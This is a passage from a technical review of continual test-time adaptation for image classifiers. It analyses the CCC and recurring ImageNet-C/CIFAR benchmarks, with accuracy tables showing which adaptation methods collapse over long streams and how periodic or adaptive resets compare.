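Press and colleagues calibrated CCC with a ResNet-50, and for that network the average difficulty varies very little between runs. Its accuracy has a spread of 0.22 points across the nine runs on Easy, 0.21 on Medium and 0.02 on Hard. Lim and colleagues reran the network and got accuracies of 33.9%, 16.9% and 1.3%, with similarly small spreads.

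These spreads compare whole runs, however, and don't measure how much the difficulty varies within a run. CIN-C has large swings in difficulty, but its spread for the source model is 0.0 because every run contains the same images in a different order. The evidence that difficulty stays steady within a CCC run comes from the calibration and the plots of accuracy during transitions.

The same streams are easier or harder for other networks. Press and colleagues tested nine without adaptation, and their accuracies ranged from 12.2% to 47.8% on Medium and from 0.8% to 24.3% on Hard. Training also changes the accuracy of a given architecture. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of the training images, scored 27.9% on Medium, compared with 17.3% for the standard version. The level names therefore describe difficulty only for a standard ResNet-50, and a strong network can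 score higher on Medium than the ResNet-50 does on Easy.

Each adapted network is compared with its own source model, so a different average accuracy would not matter much if the difficulty stayed constant. But suppose a network is much more accurate on noise than on blur. When the stream moves from noise to blur, the calibration keeps the ResNet-50 at 17% accuracy, while this network might fall from 50% to 30% (invented figures). Its accuracy would then rise and fall with the corruptions, much as it does on CIN-C.

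Press and colleagues say that vision transformers, a family of networks with a quite different design, are also stable on CCC. They base this on a plot of one, ViT-B-16, which averages 42.0% on Medium without adaptation. If the curve averages several runs, it could hide swings within individual runs, because the runs have different orders and a hard stretch in one can coincide with an easy stretch in another.

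Lim and colleagues' unadapted ViT-B-16 averaged 54.9% on Easy, 41.7% on Medium and 14.8% on Hard, with spreads between runs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 points. The runs at each level are thus nearly as comparable for this transformer as for the ResNet-50. Press and colleagues report 22.0% on Hard for the same architecture, although the two groups agree on Medium to within 0.3 points. The difference on Hard is difficult to explain, but the groups may have used different pretrained weights. If so, that would be another sign that the calibration does not carry over fully from one network to another.

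Even for a ResNet-50, the calibration holds only while the model stays unadapted, because two corruptions can leave the source model with the same accuracy even if one is much easier to correct. Results from batch-norm adaptation, which cannot accumulate damage, hint at this. Its accuracy varies by 0.74 points across the nine Medium runs, over three times as much as the source model's, so the runs must differ somewhat in how much new normalisation statistics can help. A dip in an adapted model's accuracy on CCC could still come from the mix of corruptions at that moment, but such dips should be much smaller than those on CIN-C.

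## What 7.5 million images revealed about adapting models

In 2023, Press and colleagues tested nine adaptation methods on all 27 runs of CCC. They used a standard ResNet-50 and batches of 64 images, so one run took about 117,000 adaptation steps. For comparison, they ran each method on ten orderings of CIN-C, which is a tenth as long.

Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) trains a student on a teacher's labels, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Conjugate pseudo-labels (CPL) uses a loss function chosen in an earlier training process, by meta-learning. All nine methods, including these two, use batch-norm adaptation, which recomputes the normalisation statistics on every batch. Eight also train weights. If one of those eight scores lower than batch-norm adaptation alone, its weight updates have hurt performance overall.

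The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent. A dagger marks a score below the source model's, which counts as collapse.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6† | 3.9† | 1.4† | 0.5† |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5† | 2.7† | 0.7† |
| SLR | 12.4† | 22.2† | 7.7† | 0.7† |
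| CPL | 3.0† | 0.4† | 0.2† | 0.1† |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9† | 7.7† | 1.1† |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1† | 0.2† |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

### Collapse that CIN-C missed

ETA's results differ more between the two streams than any other method's. On CIN-C it reaches 43.8% accuracy, more than any other method except RDumb, with no sign of decline. CCC-Medium is about as hard for the source model as CIN-C, but ETA scores only 1.1% there, compared with 17.3% for the source model. On CCC-Hard it scores 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

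Press and colleagues attribute CIN-C's failure to detect this mainly to its length, but their own figures suggest that some other property of CCC also contributed. If the published score is a mean over the whole run, ETA's accuracy of 1.1% over 7.5 million images amounts to about 82,500 correct predictions. Even if ETA made all of them in the first 750,000 images, its accuracy over that stretch was only 11%. It must therefore have collapsed on CCC within 750,000 images, which is the length of CIN-C, yet it did not collapse on CIN-C.

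Lim and colleagues ran ETA on the same benchmark in 2026 and got 19.0% on Medium, slightly above the source model's 16.9%, with a spread of 6.9 points between runs. A model that held 39% for the first half of the stream and then dropped to almost nothing would average about the same, so ETA probably collapsed in many of these runs too, but much later. On Hard, the two groups got similar results, 0.2% and 0.3%.

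CoTTA fits the length explanation better. It was already declining when CIN-C ended, and on CCC its mean accuracy was below the source model's at all three levels. By arithmetic, its mean of 7.7% on Medium means it could have matched the source model for up to 3.3 million images before failing, so a stream of 750,000 images may have been too short to show the failure.

Tent's collapse was marginal on CIN-C, but the CCC results mostly remove doubt about it. On CCC-Easy, Tent's mean was 30.2 points below the source model's, with a spread of 0.6, so it must have collapsed in every run.

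On CIN-C, SLR's accuracy seemed steady but poor, at roughly 10%. On CCC-Hard, it fell nearly to chance. Its mean accuracy was 22.2% on CCC-Easy, with a spread of 18.4 points, and 7.7% on CCC-Medium, with a spread of 9.0 points. Spreads that large suggest that SLR kept working in some runs and failed completely in others. Its extra term for balanced predictions evidently does not always prevent collapse.

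Press and colleagues say less about RPL, but the verdict on it also changes. It beats the source model by 3.8 points on CIN-C but scores 2.7% on CCC-Medium. It also trails the source model on a shorter stream, CIN-3DCC, by 30.0% to 31.5%. According to *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, CIN-3DCC has 600,000 images and joins twelve corruptions that account for the geometry of the photographed scene. A stream can therefore be shorter than CIN-C and still expose a collapse that CIN-C misses.

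For every adaptation method, the published spread on CIN-3DCC matches the spread on CIN-C to the last digit. This is very unlikely for two different streams, so one column was probably copied from the other. The means differ and seem unaffected.

### Counting the collapses

Press and colleagues state their main result in three ways. They write in the abstract that all state-of-the-art methods but one collapse, in the introduction that seven recent methods do worse than the source model, and in the conclusion that all current techniques collapse in some settings.

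With a ResNet-50, Tent, RPL, SLR, CPL and CoTTA score below the source model at all three levels of CCC. ETA scores below it on Medium and Hard, and EATA stays above it at all three levels. Excluding RDumb, which was new, 17 of the 21 scores from methods that train weights are below the source model's. Six of those seven methods have at least one such score, which matches the claim of "all but one".

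Batch-norm adaptation beats the source model at every level, so "all" can only refer to methods that train weights. Even then, the statement is true only if EATA fails somewhere, and EATA fails only on other networks.

By the usual definition, ETA does not collapse on the Easy level of CCC, since its average accuracy of 41.4% is 7.3 points above the source model's. But batch-norm adaptation, which only recomputes the normalisation statistics, averages 42.6%, so ETA would have done slightly better without training any weights. Of the seven older methods that train weights, only EATA beats batch-norm adaptation at any level of CCC.

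### EATA on vision transformers

The evidence against EATA comes from ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. EATA raises this network's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4% on CIN-C but lowers it from 42.0% to 38.5% on CCC-Medium. Someone who had tested only on CIN-C would have chosen EATA over leaving the model unadapted, and would have lost 3.5 points on the longer stream.

Press and colleagues' results on CCC-Hard contain other exceptions to EATA's stability, though the paper presents this as the only one. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the three transformers they tested.

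| Network | Level | Source model | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Medium | 42.0 | 38.5† | 50.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | Hard | 22.0 | 8.6† | 23.8 |
| MaxViT | Medium | 45.1 | 47.1 | 49.9 |
| MaxViT | Hard | 22.0 | 15.4† | 22.0 |
| Swin | Medium | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Swin | Hard | 9.3 | 8.6† | 8.0† |

EATA falls below the source model in four of the six cases, but never on the other six networks, which are all convolutional. RDumb also falls below the source model once, by 1.3 points with Swin on Hard, and only matches it with MaxViT. The claim that periodic resets avoid collapse is therefore slightly too strong. A reset reverses earlier losses, but a method can still lose accuracy in the 1,000 steps between resets.

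Part of the difference between the two families may come from normalisation. ViT-B-16 normalises each image separately, so it has no outdated batch statistics to replace. A ResNet-50 gains 10.6 points on CCC-Medium from new batch statistics alone, and weight updates can then lower its accuracy by that much before it falls below the source model's. ViT-B-16 doesn't get this gain, which would make it a stricter test of the weight updates.

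Strengthening EATA's weight penalty, the obvious remedy, lowered accuracy when Press and colleagues tried it with ViT-B-16 on CCC-Medium. Accuracy was 38.5% with the penalty's coefficient at its original value of 2,000, 27.8% at 3,000 and 16.5% at 4,000.

This is strange, because a penalty strong enough to freeze the weights should reproduce the source model's 42.0%. The update steps may be too large. The penalty's pull grows with its coefficient, so at a fixed learning rate, a large enough coefficient makes the weights overshoot their source values instead of settling there. Press and colleagues do not report results for smaller coefficients or a lower learning rate on this network, so the experiment doesn't rule out a stable version of EATA.

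Press and colleagues also implemented EATA differently from the official code. EATA needs sample images to estimate which weights are important, and the official code uses clean ImageNet photographs. Press and colleagues argued that a deployed method should not have access to these, so they used the first 2,000 images of the test stream instead. The transformer result is therefore evidence against their version of EATA, and the official version might have done better.

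### The periodic reset as a yardstick

RDumb resets to the source model every 1,000 steps, or about 117 times in one CCC run. Press and colleagues chose this interval using four corruptions outside the usual fifteen, repeating them until the model had seen 750,000 images. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.0% at 500, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. In this range, resetting too often lowered accuracy more than resetting too rarely, and the exact interval hardly mattered above 500 steps.

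ETA and RDumb differ only in the resets, so the gap between them shows how much ETA loses by keeping its updates for more than 1,000 steps. The gap is 2.7 points on CIN-C, 7.9 on CCC-Easy, 37.8 on CCC-Medium and 9.4 on CCC-Hard.

RDumb regularly discards what it has learned, so it cannot use anything from more than 64,000 images ago. A method said to accumulate useful knowledge over a long run should beat it, but in the 2023 tests with a ResNet-50 none did. RDumb is therefore a much harder baseline to beat than the source model. On CCC-Medium, EATA's accuracy of 35.4% is about twice the source model's but 3.5 points below RDumb's.

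Beating RDumb is weaker evidence than losing to it, because a method with a better loss can gain accuracy within each 1,000 steps without retaining anything for longer. Separating the effect of a better loss from that of longer retention requires running the same loss with and without the periodic resets.

RDumb's lead over EATA on CIN-C depends on how EATA's penalty is tuned. When Press and colleagues tuned the penalty coefficient on the four extra corruptions, the best value was 100, which gave EATA 46.7% on CIN-C, marginally above RDumb's 46.5%, but only 3.8% on CCC-Hard. They kept the original coefficient of 2,000, which gave 41.8% on CIN-C, because its average on CCC was higher. Tuning on a short stream thus selected a setting that did badly on the hardest long one, while RDumb used a single setting for both.

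RDumb was also less sensitive to the uncertainty threshold above which a method skips images. At the most permissive threshold tested, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on all levels of CCC, while RDumb's did not.

Whether RDumb or EATA scores higher depends on the network and the difficulty level. On CCC-Medium, RDumb beat EATA on seven of the nine networks, by 4.5 points on average, and lost on the other two by a quarter of a point. On CCC-Hard, it won on only five, although its margin on ViT-B-16 was 15.2 points (calculated from the published scores).

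### RoTTA and PeTTA over 80,000 steps

Hoang and colleagues tested RoTTA and their own method, PeTTA, on CCC for the 2024 conference version of their paper. They adapted for 80,000 steps, or 5.1 million images, and reported the error for each interval of roughly 6,700 steps. Unlike a single mean, these interval errors show when a method fails.

The source model's error stayed at 83% or 84% throughout, which corresponds to CCC-Medium. RoTTA's average error of 95% over the whole run implies an error of about 69% in the first interval, lower than the source model's. Its error rose to 85% in the second interval and 96% in the fourth, and rounded to 100% from the sixth onward. RoTTA became less accurate than the source model between 430,000 and 860,000 images, close to the length of CIN-C.

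PeTTA's error was 67% in the first interval and between 62% and 68% after that, with no upward trend. This is good evidence that PeTTA is stable at that level of difficulty. Hoang and colleagues conclude that CCC and their own repeating stream lead to similar observations, although CCC is more complicated to build.

Lim and colleagues later ran both methods on the full benchmark. RoTTA collapsed again, to 1.8% accuracy on Medium. PeTTA stayed above the source model at all three levels, but its 22.6% accuracy on Medium was well below the 36% implied by Hoang and colleagues' error rate. It was also below the 27.9% that Press and colleagues measured for batch-norm adaptation, a rough but reasonable comparison because the two source models differ by only 0.4 points. PeTTA seems to have avoided collapse here partly by adapting very little.

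### The 2026 re-runs

Lim and colleagues ran more than a dozen methods in one code base instead of copying published scores. Press and colleagues had not tested the following six:

- SAR (2023) resets the model when its predictions become extremely confident.
- ViDA (2024) trains small adapter modules.
- CMF (2024) blends the adapted weights with a copy of the source model that itself changes slowly.
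- PALM (2025) adjusts the learning rate during adaptation.
- COME (2025) replaces entropy minimisation with a more conservative version.
- ReservoirTTA (2025) is an add-on for evolving and recurring domains.

The table shows their mean accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50. Daggers have the same meaning as before, and a plus sign means an add-on was combined with an existing method.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
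|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| RoTTA | 2.3† | 1.8† | 0.7† |
| ViDA | 12.7† | 5.8† | 0.4† |
| PALM | 1.6† | 0.7† | 0.1† |
| CoTTA | 17.5† | 9.8† | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9† |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3† |
| ETA + COME | 6.3† | 0.6† | 0.1† |
| ETA + ReservoirTTA | 48.9 | 42.0 | 1.2† |
| ETA + RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
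| ETA + ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8† |
| EATA + COME | 46.7 | 36.6 | 0.8† |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID + ReservoirTTA | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.7 |
| ROID + RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID + ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

EATA was the only older method that trained weights and survived CCC with a ResNet-50 in 2023. Press and colleagues measured 8.7% on Hard that year, but here EATA scores 0.8%. On this evidence, all the older methods that train weights collapse, though EATA does so only on the hardest level, and the 2023 runs contradict that result.

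ROID stays more accurate than the source model without any full reset. It blends its weights with the source weights at every step, which amounts to a small partial reset. Adding RDumb's resets to ROID raises its accuracy on Hard by 2.9 points but lowers it slightly on Easy and Medium.

Among the methods from 2025, PALM falls below the source model at every level and also on CIN-C, where it scores 12.7% against the source model's 18.0%. COME's results depend on the method it is combined with. It collapses only on Hard with EATA, but at all three levels with ETA. With ROID it scores between 0.12% and 0.13% everywhere, which is practically chance. ReservoirTTA falls below the source model only when combined with ETA on Hard, by about 0.1 points with a spread of 0.8, so the difference may be noise.

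Margins on Hard are generally tiny because the source model is right on barely one image in eighty. An operator would not care whether accuracy is 0.8% or 1.3%. Batch-norm adaptation's 6.8% in the 2023 runs is a more useful threshold on Hard, and SAR, CoTTA and PeTTA also fall short of it.

Hard is a more meaningful test for transformers, because ViT-B-16 gets 14.8% there without adaptation. REM, another entropy-based method from 2025, has the highest accuracy on Easy and Medium, with 66.2% and 58.0%. On Hard it drops to 11.0%, with a spread of 9.9 points, so it probably collapsed in some runs and not in others. CMF gets 1.8% on Hard, and ROID gets 14.3%, just below the source model and also with a wide spread. ETA is less accurate than the source model at all three levels, so its resistance to collapse on Easy with a ResNet-50 does not carry over to this network.

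### New rules for resetting

Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset, in a setting where its mean accuracy was 9.8%. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and about 40% lowered it, by 11.6 points on average. These figures imply that the average reset initially lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

After a harmful reset, RDumb took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier peak. Lim and colleagues infer that recovery takes up 20% of the run, which would be true if every reset were harmful. But their definition suggests that the average covers only the harmful resets, which are 40% of the total. In that case, recovery takes up closer to 9% of the run.

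Their method, ASR, is meant to reset the model only when necessary. It averages the raw class scores over a batch, turns the average into probabilities and measures how concentrated these are. When the concentration rises above its running average, ASR resets some of the layers, starting at the output, and it resets more of them the larger the rise. A penalty then draws important weights back towards the average of their earlier adapted values, so that a reset loses less of what the model had learned.

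With the same code base and loss, ASR beats RDumb at all three levels. With ETA's loss, the gain is 1.7 points on Easy, 2.5 on Medium and 7.3 on Hard. With ROID's, it is 1.7, 2.8 and 6.8 points. Lim and colleagues describe the 6.8-point gain as a 44% improvement, the relative increase from 15.4% to 22.2%. Because the loss is the same, the gains cannot come from a different loss that adapts better in the short term. The extra penalty might explain part of them, so the researchers also removed the components one by one, with a single run per level.

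On Hard, the full method scored 21.4% in that test, compared with 11.8% for ROID alone. Resetting every 20,000 steps instead of on demand lowered the score to 17.2%, and resetting all layers instead of some lowered it to 16.0%. Removing the penalty lowered it only to 20.2%. The timing and extent of the resets therefore account for most of the gain over ROID.

However, Lim and colleagues tuned ASR on 5% of a held-out run of CCC-Hard, the level where it gains most. ASR also took 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID with or without RDumb. With ViT-B-16, ASR's advantage over RDumb shrinks to 2.4 points on Hard, using ROID, and 0.9 on Easy.

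On their variant of CCC-Hard with irregular durations, RDumb no longer helped ROID. ROID's accuracy was 16.0% with RDumb, 16.5% without resets and 21.6% with ASR. RDumb's advantage disappeared mainly because ROID without resets did much better than on the corresponding original run, where it scored 9.6%. Accuracy with RDumb also rose, from 14.0%, so the result does not show that irregular timing hurts RDumb.

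*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also replaces the fixed reset schedule. One version tracks the entropy of the predictions, and another tracks how far the predicted class probabilities have moved from a reference distribution. Each keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the value it tracks, and resets the model when the current value is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. The reset is either full or soft. A soft reset mixes the source weights with the adapted ones.

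On CCC-Medium, the entropy rule with full resets did best, averaging 44.2% accuracy against 41.6% for RDumb. Most of its advantage came at the fastest transition speed, where it led by 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 at the slowest. The soft versions both averaged 41.7%, no real improvement over RDumb, and both did worse than RDumb at the two slower speeds. Mishra gives the overall gain as 3–5 points in the conclusion and 2–3 in the abstract, and the scores support the abstract's figure.

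Each of these runs contains one million images rather than 7.5 million. That works out to about 15,600 steps and, at the slowest speed, only about six transitions between corruptions. This is long enough to compare reset rules but provides little evidence about stability over a full run. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.0 standard deviations lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 42.8%, which would halve the lead. Mishra seems to have chosen the threshold on the same benchmark used for the final comparison.

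*Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different warning sign. Its method, ABR, compares the current model's predictions with those of the previous model and counts the images whose predicted class has changed, giving more weight to confident changes. In the paper's trials, resets worked best immediately after this measure began to rise steeply.

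ABR then sets each weight to λ times its source value plus (1 − λ) times its current value, where

λ = F / (F + F_min).

F is the current measure of changed predictions and F_min is the lowest value so far. A reset happens only after F has risen above F_min, so λ is always more than one half. If F is three times F_min, the new model is 75% source model.

ABR, which builds on EATA, scored 51.4% on CCC-Easy, 43.7% on Medium and 12.7% on Hard. Wang, Tong and colleagues compare this with 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% for RDumb. Their figures for RDumb and the other methods from the 2023 experiment match Press and colleagues', so they apparently copied them rather than measuring again. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, because EATA alone scored 3.8 points higher on Medium in Lim and colleagues' code than in the 2023 runs. We calculate that ABR would lead EATA with RDumb's resets, as run in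 that code, by 1.5 points on Easy, 3.8 on Medium and 1.6 on Hard. The lead is probably real on Medium, but on Easy and Hard it is too small to be sure of when the implementations differ.

None of the three new methods falls below the source model on CCC in its own paper. ASR has the broadest evidence, with full-length runs on two networks and with several losses. ABR has full-length runs on a ResNet-50, and RDumb++ has only the short runs at one level.

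Some newer results reported under the name CCC come from much shorter runs still. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses nine splits per level, each with 50,000 images. Its new method has the lowest error in eight of nine comparisons. Six of the nine use CCC, and the other three use a CIFAR-10-C stream or an ImageNet-C stream that repeats twenty times. The CCC comparisons cannot show whether the method withstands long adaptation, because at 64 images per batch each split ends after 782 steps, before RDumb would have first reset.

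## Twenty visits to the same corruptions: recurring test-time adaptation

CCC required a calibration over 463 million images before it could generate test streams. Hoang and colleagues get a long stream with much less work by going through an ordinary test set twenty times, a setting they call recurring test-time adaptation (recurring TTA). Each visit is one complete pass through the list of domains, which return in the same order every time. Images of the same class arrive close together.

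Their example is a surveillance camera that records under the same lighting conditions day after day. When a corruption recurs, the model has already adapted to it, so its error should be no higher than before. If the error has risen, the updates in between have harmed the model.

### The stream and its length

Each visit follows the stream Yuan and colleagues built for RoTTA, which combines changing corruptions with correlated labels. The original stream runs through the corruptions only once. On CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, a visit consists of the fifteen corruptions at severity 5, starting with motion blur, snow and fog and ending with pixelation, JPEG compression and impulse noise. A fourth task uses DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles. A network trained on photographs of 126 kinds of object classifies clip art, then paintings, then sketches.

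In the table below, the totals and step counts are arithmetic, for a batch size of 64.

| Task | Classes | Images per visit | Images in 20 visits | Adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 150,000 | 3.0 million | about 46,900 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 150,000 | 3.0 million | about 46,900 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 75,000 | 1.5 million | about 23,400 |
| DomainNet | 126 | 72,712 | 1.45 million | about 22,700 |

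The ImageNet-C task uses 5,000 images per corruption, so one visit is as long as the short ImageNet-C stream described earlier. Twenty visits are twice as long as CIN-C and a fifth as long as a CCC run.

In drafts of the paper, Hoang and colleagues first called the setting "episodic" TTA and later "repeating" TTA. Some tables in the final version still have "episodic" in their headings.

Repeating the same images makes decline easy to measure. In recurring TTA, the source model's error is the same on every visit, so a rise from one visit to the next must come from the adapted model. On CIN-C, error can also rise because the next corruption is harder.

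However, the stream contains little new material. Each CIFAR photograph appears 300 times, twenty times in each of its fifteen corrupted versions, without the random crops that CCC applies. Hoang and colleagues regard this as the most basic case and argue that any method meant for long use must at least handle conditions that return. Failures on this stream are therefore worth taking seriously. Stability is weaker evidence, because a method that copes with the same images twenty times might still fail on three million different ones.

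### How a Dirichlet draw bunches the labels

*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a common method for generating streams with correlated labels. The method divides a domain into consecutive slots. For each class, it draws proportions that add up to one and distributes the class's images over the slots accordingly. It then shuffles the images within each slot.

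The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a single setting here, the concentration parameter. Take a domain with 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 ships, and three slots. With a concentration of 100, each class's shares would all be close to a third, so each slot would hold about 33 images of each class. With a concentration of 0.1, most of a class usually lands in one slot. One draw might look like this (invented figures):

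| Class | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Ship | 0 | 88 | 12 |

With batches of 30, the first three batches contain almost only cats, and about the next three contain mostly ships. Every image still appears exactly once, so the three classes remain equally common over the whole domain. In other draws, two classes might share a slot and leave another slot nearly empty.

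Hoang and colleagues set the concentration to 0.1 on three of the tasks and to 0.01 on CIFAR-100-C. The same value can bunch labels very differently on different datasets, because the recipe above sets the number of slots to the number of classes or the number of batches, whichever is smaller. A CIFAR-10-C corruption therefore has ten slots of about 1,000 images each, while an ImageNet-C corruption has 78 slots of about 64 images.

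If Hoang and colleagues followed that rule, we calculate that two images from the same slot would share a class nearly 40% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 10% for independent labels. On ImageNet-C, they would share a class less than 1% of the time, and a batch of 64 images would contain about 50 different classes, compared with about 62 for independent labels. The "correlated" ImageNet-C stream may therefore be only slightly correlated, which would help explain some of the results.

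### Error by visit

Hoang and colleagues ran up to ten methods on each task and reported the mean error for every visit. The table shows the error in per cent for selected methods and visits.

| Task | Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| | RoTTA | 24.6 | 29.6 | 38.2 | 46.2 | 54.1 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
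| | TRIBE | 15.3 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| | PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| | CoTTA | 82.2 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| | EATA | 81.6 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| | ROID | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet-C | Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| | RoTTA | 68.3 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
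| | TRIBE | 63.6 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| | PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.2 |
| | CoTTA | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| | EATA | 60.4 | 65.4 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| | ROID | 62.7 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Some methods start well and deteriorate, some are already worse than the source model on the first visit, and some hold steady. Only the first pattern is evidence that a longer test reveals failures a short one misses. The same method can also behave differently on different tasks. EATA fails on the first visit to CIFAR-10-C but takes six visits to collapse on ImageNet-C, and ROID does badly on CIFAR-10-C but very well on ImageNet-C.

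### Slow decline

RoTTA is the clearest case. On the first visit to CIFAR-10-C, its error is within 0.3 points of PeTTA's and almost 19 points below the source model's. Its error then rises on each of the remaining nineteen visits. By the usual definition, RoTTA has collapsed by visit 7, when its error reaches 46.2%, above the source model's 43.5%.

RoTTA's class-balanced memory was designed for correlated labels and gives good results at first, so its decline cannot come from a failure to handle such labels as such. RoTTA also collapses on the other three tasks. The table shows when the error rises above the source model's, both for individual visits and for the mean of all visits so far. The last two columns are calculated from the published errors and visit lengths.

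| Task | Method | Visit that passes the source model | Images before and after that visit | Visit at which the mean so far passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | RoTTA | 7 | 900,000 to 1.05 million | 13 |
| CIFAR-100-C | RoTTA | 6 | 750,000 to 900,000 | 10 |
| DomainNet | RoTTA | 4 | 218,000 to 291,000 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | EATA | 6 | 375,000 to 450,000 | 12 |
| ImageNet-C | RoTTA | 7 | 450,000 to 525,000 | 14 |
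| ImageNet-C | TRIBE | 11 | 750,000 to 825,000 | 18 |

The running mean error lags far behind the error on the current visit. After 17 visits on ImageNet-C, TRIBE's mean error was 81.6%, just below the source model's 82.0%, even though its error had exceeded 99% on each of the last five visits.

These crossing points are approximate. All the errors except PeTTA's seem to come from single runs, and RoTTA's error on ImageNet-C exceeds the source model's by only 0.7 points on visit 7. PeTTA's error on a given visit to ImageNet-C had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.4 points across runs, so with another random seed RoTTA might well have crossed a visit earlier or later, though the overall decline is far too large to be noise.

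Early improvement makes the decline harder to anticipate. On ImageNet-C, RoTTA's error falls from 68.3% to 61.8% over the first three visits, so repeated exposure would have appeared to help if testing had stopped there. EATA also improves slightly on its second visit, when it has the lowest error of any method in the comparison.

The rise is not always steady, either. RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rises steadily by a few points per visit, but on ImageNet-C it jumps from 82.7% to 95.1% between visits 7 and 8. TRIBE's error on ImageNet-C rises by about two points per visit for most of its decline, then goes from 79.8% to 96.5% in two visits. An operator who checked the model against labelled images once per visit would have had little warning of these jumps.

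EATA collapses here within 450,000 images, which is hard to reconcile with the CCC experiments. There it stayed above the source model's accuracy through 7.5 million images on Medium, in runs by Press and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues. Correlated labels are one difference, though perhaps a small one on ImageNet-C. Hoang and colleagues also used different pretrained weights for the ResNet-50. Unless they state otherwise, they used the same optimiser and learning rate for every method, and these may not have suited EATA.

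### Failure on the first visit

CoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C is 82.2% on the first visit, almost twice the source model's. Guessing among the ten equally common classes would give 90%. If CoTTA was guessing once it had failed, its average error implies that it processed at most about 25,000 of the 150,000 images at the source model's error rate. On that assumption, it failed within roughly its first 400 steps, and the other nineteen visits only confirm the failure.

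Length has little to do with this, because CoTTA handles an equally long stream well if the labels are independent. Wang and colleagues measured a mean error of 16.2% on CIFAR-10-C in the CoTTA paper, and *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) reported 17.8% with independent labels. *NOTE* also reported that most existing methods failed on correlated labels even without repetition, more than a year before the recurring stream existed.

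Gong and colleagues give two reasons. The first is the distortion of batch statistics described earlier, which makes the normalisation layer remove some of the evidence for the dominant class. The second is that the training loss on a batch dominated by one class pushes the weights towards predicting that class, and a different class may dominate the next batch.

The first problem spoils predictions even if no weights change, whereas the second accumulates. ROID's results on CIFAR-10-C look like the first problem. Its error stays between 72.4% and 73.1% on all twenty visits, so damage is not accumulating from one visit to the next. Something about this stream raises its error about 29 points above the source model's on every visit. ROID has a correction for shifts in class frequency, but the distorted normalisation probably does its damage before that correction applies.

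CoTTA's error keeps rising after the first visit, from 82.2% to 89.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, its error starts at 53.4%, already 6.9 points above the source model's, and climbs to 97.6%. By the definition used here, it had collapsed there by the first visit, but a single pass would not have shown how much worse it would get.

Correlated labels do not obviously explain CoTTA's 98.6% error on the first visit to ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues reported 63.0% for the same method over ten orders of the corruptions, possibly at the same length. If batches here contain about 50 classes, the change in label order seems too small to explain a 35-point gap. The shared training settings are again a possible cause, and this score is better evidence about the set-up than about how CoTTA performs over a long run.

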